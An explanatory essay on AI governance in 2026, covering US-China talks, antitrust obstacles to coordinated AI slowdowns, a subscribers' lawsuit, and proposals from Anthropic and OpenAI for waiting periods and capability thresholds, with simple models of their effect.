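The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to slow it down. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a regular dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. One aim of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

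In September the United States and China set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

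Even the incident channel needs rules that don't exist yet. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it would not reveal a secret training run. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

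Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before the trip that the dialogue should also help the countries share good methods for testing advanced models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI, and an outsider would find it very hard to check whether a human made a military decision.

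Chips are still a source of conflict. Three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Xi called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control. But Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump, in a speech in Shenzhen, rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology. The presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

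## Agreements between companies, antitrust law and mandatory waiting periods

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the speed of AI development, but either government could slow its own companies without a treaty. If a law makes every company wait, each loses less than it would by waiting alone, because its rivals can't use the time to overtake it.

### Why a common delay costs less

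In the first example with two developers, each gains 0.38 by deploying early if its rival waits, and 0.40 if its rival deploys early too. A law that fines developers more than 0.40, or two fifths of the prize, for deploying early therefore makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fine has to be twice as large. Under such a law, the developers don't need to trust each other as long as they believe that the regulator will act.

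Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula can show how the cost of a delay depends on which other companies are delayed. This example uses their model with α = 2 and β = 1, but with three equal companies, where each rival has half the effect of the single rival in the original. Some of the companies then give up 0.1 of capability.

| Companies that slow down | Change in profit for each of them | Change in profit for each of the others |
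|---|---|---|
| One | −18% | +5% |
| Two | −14% | +11% |
| All three | −10% | – |

When all three slow down, each still loses 10%, because customers pay less for weaker products. The common rule removes the rest of the loss, which came from falling behind.

The rule works this well only if it covers every important competitor. When two companies slow down and the third doesn't, the third gains 11%, and its systems may soon be the most dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded companies near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree.

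### What antitrust law forbids

American companies can't safely get the same result by agreeing among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of AI pacing that courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

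A court might see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety defence would then be unlikely to save the agreement. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was unsafe.

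The American government has also challenged agreements to slow innovation, so AI companies that agreed to slow their research might face a challenge even if they went on selling as much access to their existing models as customers wanted. In 1969 the government sued the country's main car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case. The law is suspicious of such deals because competitors can use them, as the car makers were accused of doing, to avoid spending money on making their products less harmful.

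The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has given some joint research limited protection from antitrust law since 1984, and some joint production since 1993. Courts must judge the ventures it covers by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing the agreement are also liable only for actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. However, the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. AI companies could therefore use it to run a joint safety laboratory, but probably not to limit the size of each other's training runs.

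In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or issue a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, customers still could, so only Congress could give the companies full protection.

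### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make AI subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all the other paying subscribers in the country.

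The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They also cite a statement that senior AI employees signed in July, apparently the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object to companies settling privately among themselves whether to slow down. They don't want AI companies to be reckless, and they accept that each company may slow down by its own choice. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also don't mind companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

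To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to offer facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly since Amodei and Altman did not promise each other to slow down.

As of 19 September, the companies had not responded, and no judge had considered whether the four subscribers could represent others. Even a weak case may discourage companies from discussing a slowdown, because a company that loses could owe millions of customers three times the damage they suffered.

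### Amodei's five principles

A law avoids most of this difficulty. A company that obeys the government isn't making an agreement with its rivals, and American courts generally protect companies that ask for a law together, even one that would reduce competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for such a law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises them as follows:

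1. Companies assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private organisations test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the regulator can block a model that is too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
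4. Each company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered a limit on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. An inspector could check such a limit fairly easily, but it would apply however safe or dangerous the models were. Amodei prefers levels of capability that a regulator would set. Companies could then move faster when their safeguards improved, but the regulator would need tests that reliably show when safeguards are good enough.

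Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm they caused. thezvi agrees with him on both points but doubts that the first three principles would have much force. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily satisfy a reporting rule without revealing much. He also says companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because the companies want to protect trade secrets. If so, evaluators may be less able than Amodei's plan assumes to check whether rivals are slowing down.

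Amodei's essay goes well beyond the draft bill that his company, Anthropic, had been circulating to lawmakers in October. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government could have stopped a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have needed an order from a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After it leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, so the next draft will be a better guide to what Anthropic wants.

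Among the other proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The rules already in force are much milder. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to wait before deploying a model.

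### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic CEO Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future models more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei said the period might get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

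The delay is shorter than it sounds, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits. If a new model would make research m times as fast, a wait of w days sets the company back by

w · (1 − 1/m).

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays research by 45 days. If it makes research only a quarter faster, the delay is 18 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when a new model is a large improvement.

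Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next model and every new model doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, later models take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. The table shows when the company would finish the sixth model.

| Waiting period | Sixth model finished after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 months | – |
| 14 days | 24.8 months | 1.2 months |
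| 60 days | 28.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 90 days | 30.0 months | 6.4 months |

In this example, a company with no waiting period would finish an unlimited number of models by the end of the second year. Any fixed waiting period prevents that, because a model can't speed up research until its waiting period ends. In reality, chip shortages and the time experiments take would also slow the company down.

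Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait would gain at most 84 days over six generations of models, and calls it hopelessly inadequate. Even 84 days is generous, since he assumes that all progress stops during each wait. He also criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer 90-day wait alone, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay. Amodei probably chose not to because, in this example, waiting 90 days each time would eventually put Anthropic more than six months behind, which is probably more than its whole lead over American rivals.

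### Whether it works like a control rod

Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. In both cases, the danger lies in a loop, because one fission causes the next and one AI model can help build a better one. An operator can weaken the reaction with a control rod and still use the reactor's heat, just as customers could keep using an AI model during its waiting period.

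However, a waiting period is more like the delayed neutrons than a control rod, which lowers the multiplication factor k and can stop the reaction if inserted far enough. Delayed neutrons slow a reaction so that people can respond, but can't stop it by themselves. A waiting period similarly adds time between models without changing how much each one improves the next. The extra time is valuable if someone uses it to test the new model and has the power to hold it back. Amodei's second and fifth principles would give a regulator that power, so the value of the waiting period depends on them.

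Delayed neutrons stop helping once a reactor is prompt critical. A waiting period could similarly stop helping if companies improved their models in many small steps, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable, because they could then use each improvement immediately. The exemption for safety work might be another way around the rule, because methods for understanding a model can also help researchers make it more capable.

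Reactor operators can also measure how fast the reaction is growing, and they know roughly how much each control rod will slow it. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of how much one AI model speeds up work on the next, so an AI regulator would have to guess whether 60 days was enough.

### OpenAI's limit and the White House accord

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

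NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on the text and on how a company divides it into pieces. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's Pachocki admits companies will find it hard to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its private code. Amodei still welcomed the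 measure as a step towards a common standard.

OpenAI said that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether its rivals followed similar standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind. Amodei reasons the same way, but OpenAI relies on the companies to agree. It doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would still gain by breaking the agreement if there were no penalty, and antitrust law makes an agreement between the companies risky.

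Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had been more specific about enforcement. It suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year, with an international agency to inspect them.

Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could show whether a company keeps its own rules, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments.

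### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would keep them behind the current leaders. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, thinks the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he predicts that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, says smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects especially to a slowdown that the leading companies arrange in private.

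Lawmakers could address much of this by slowing only the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses, because rules based on a model's features soon go out of date. Their approach would also spare small companies. If the leaders had to work at half speed, a company six months behind that continued at full speed would catch up in a year.

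But the company that caught up would be an important competitor outside the rule. The regulator would have to bring it under the rule before it overtook the others, and might not notice in time if a small company found a much cheaper way to train AI. Exempting smaller companies means that a slowdown need not freeze the ranking, but the leaders would still keep their customers and most of the world's computing power.

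### How regulators could go wrong

The leaders might also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to do this by spreading fear. The October draft bill gave critics more reason for suspicion. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and people are already wary of the industry.

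Tabarrok's reply is more convincing about passing a law than about carrying it out. Once the public had lost interest, a regulator would still have to set capability levels and decide which research counted as safety work, and the companies would know far more about both than anyone else. Congress could avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest by making safety an AI regulator's only job. Keeping companies liable for harm, as Amodei wants, would also help, because victims could still sue if the rules were too weak.

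Neither measure helps if the rules are too strict. A regulator gets the blame when a model it approved causes a disaster, but few people notice when a waiting period it extended delays a cure. Lawmakers could make extensions expire unless the regulator justified them again, but ending one would still be hard to justify without a reliable safety test.

The US government can already block access to some models without such a law. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions. A law written for the purpose could at least specify what evidence the government needs and how a company can appeal.

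### Companies the law cannot reach

American law can't slow a company in China. President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, wrote about fears of AI that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures that hold China back. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

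Losing more than six months, as in the waiting-period example, would use up much or all of the lead Amodei estimates the United States has over China, unless export controls worked or China slowed down too. The controls may also make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media saw Amodei's September proposal as a response to Chinese competition, and that *China Daily* complained that a global framework without China "is not quite global".

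Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, favors negotiating with China to stop training and releasing new models until both governments can be sure of keeping AI under control. Amodei wrote in September that any agreement must have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that a breach would not threaten a country's survival. A waiting period would be especially hard to monitor across borders, because inspectors would have to find out which model a company's researchers were using, and for what.
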